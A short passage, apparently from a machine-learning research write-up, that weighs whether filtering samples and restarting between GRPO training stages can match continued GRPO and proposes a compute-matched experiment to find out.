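Chaudhry found that one round of filtering recovered less than half of GRPO's gain, but this is at most weak evidence against filtering between GRPO stages. Chaudhry's samples came from the starting model before any further training, whereas here they come from a policy that GRPO has already improved, which makes the step closer to distillation from a stronger teacher. It is still unclear whether filtering and restarting works better than simply continuing GRPO. To test this, developers could take two copies of the policy from the first GRPO stage,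 continue GRPO on one, and put the other through filtering, a restart and a second GRPO stage, using the same total computation for each.
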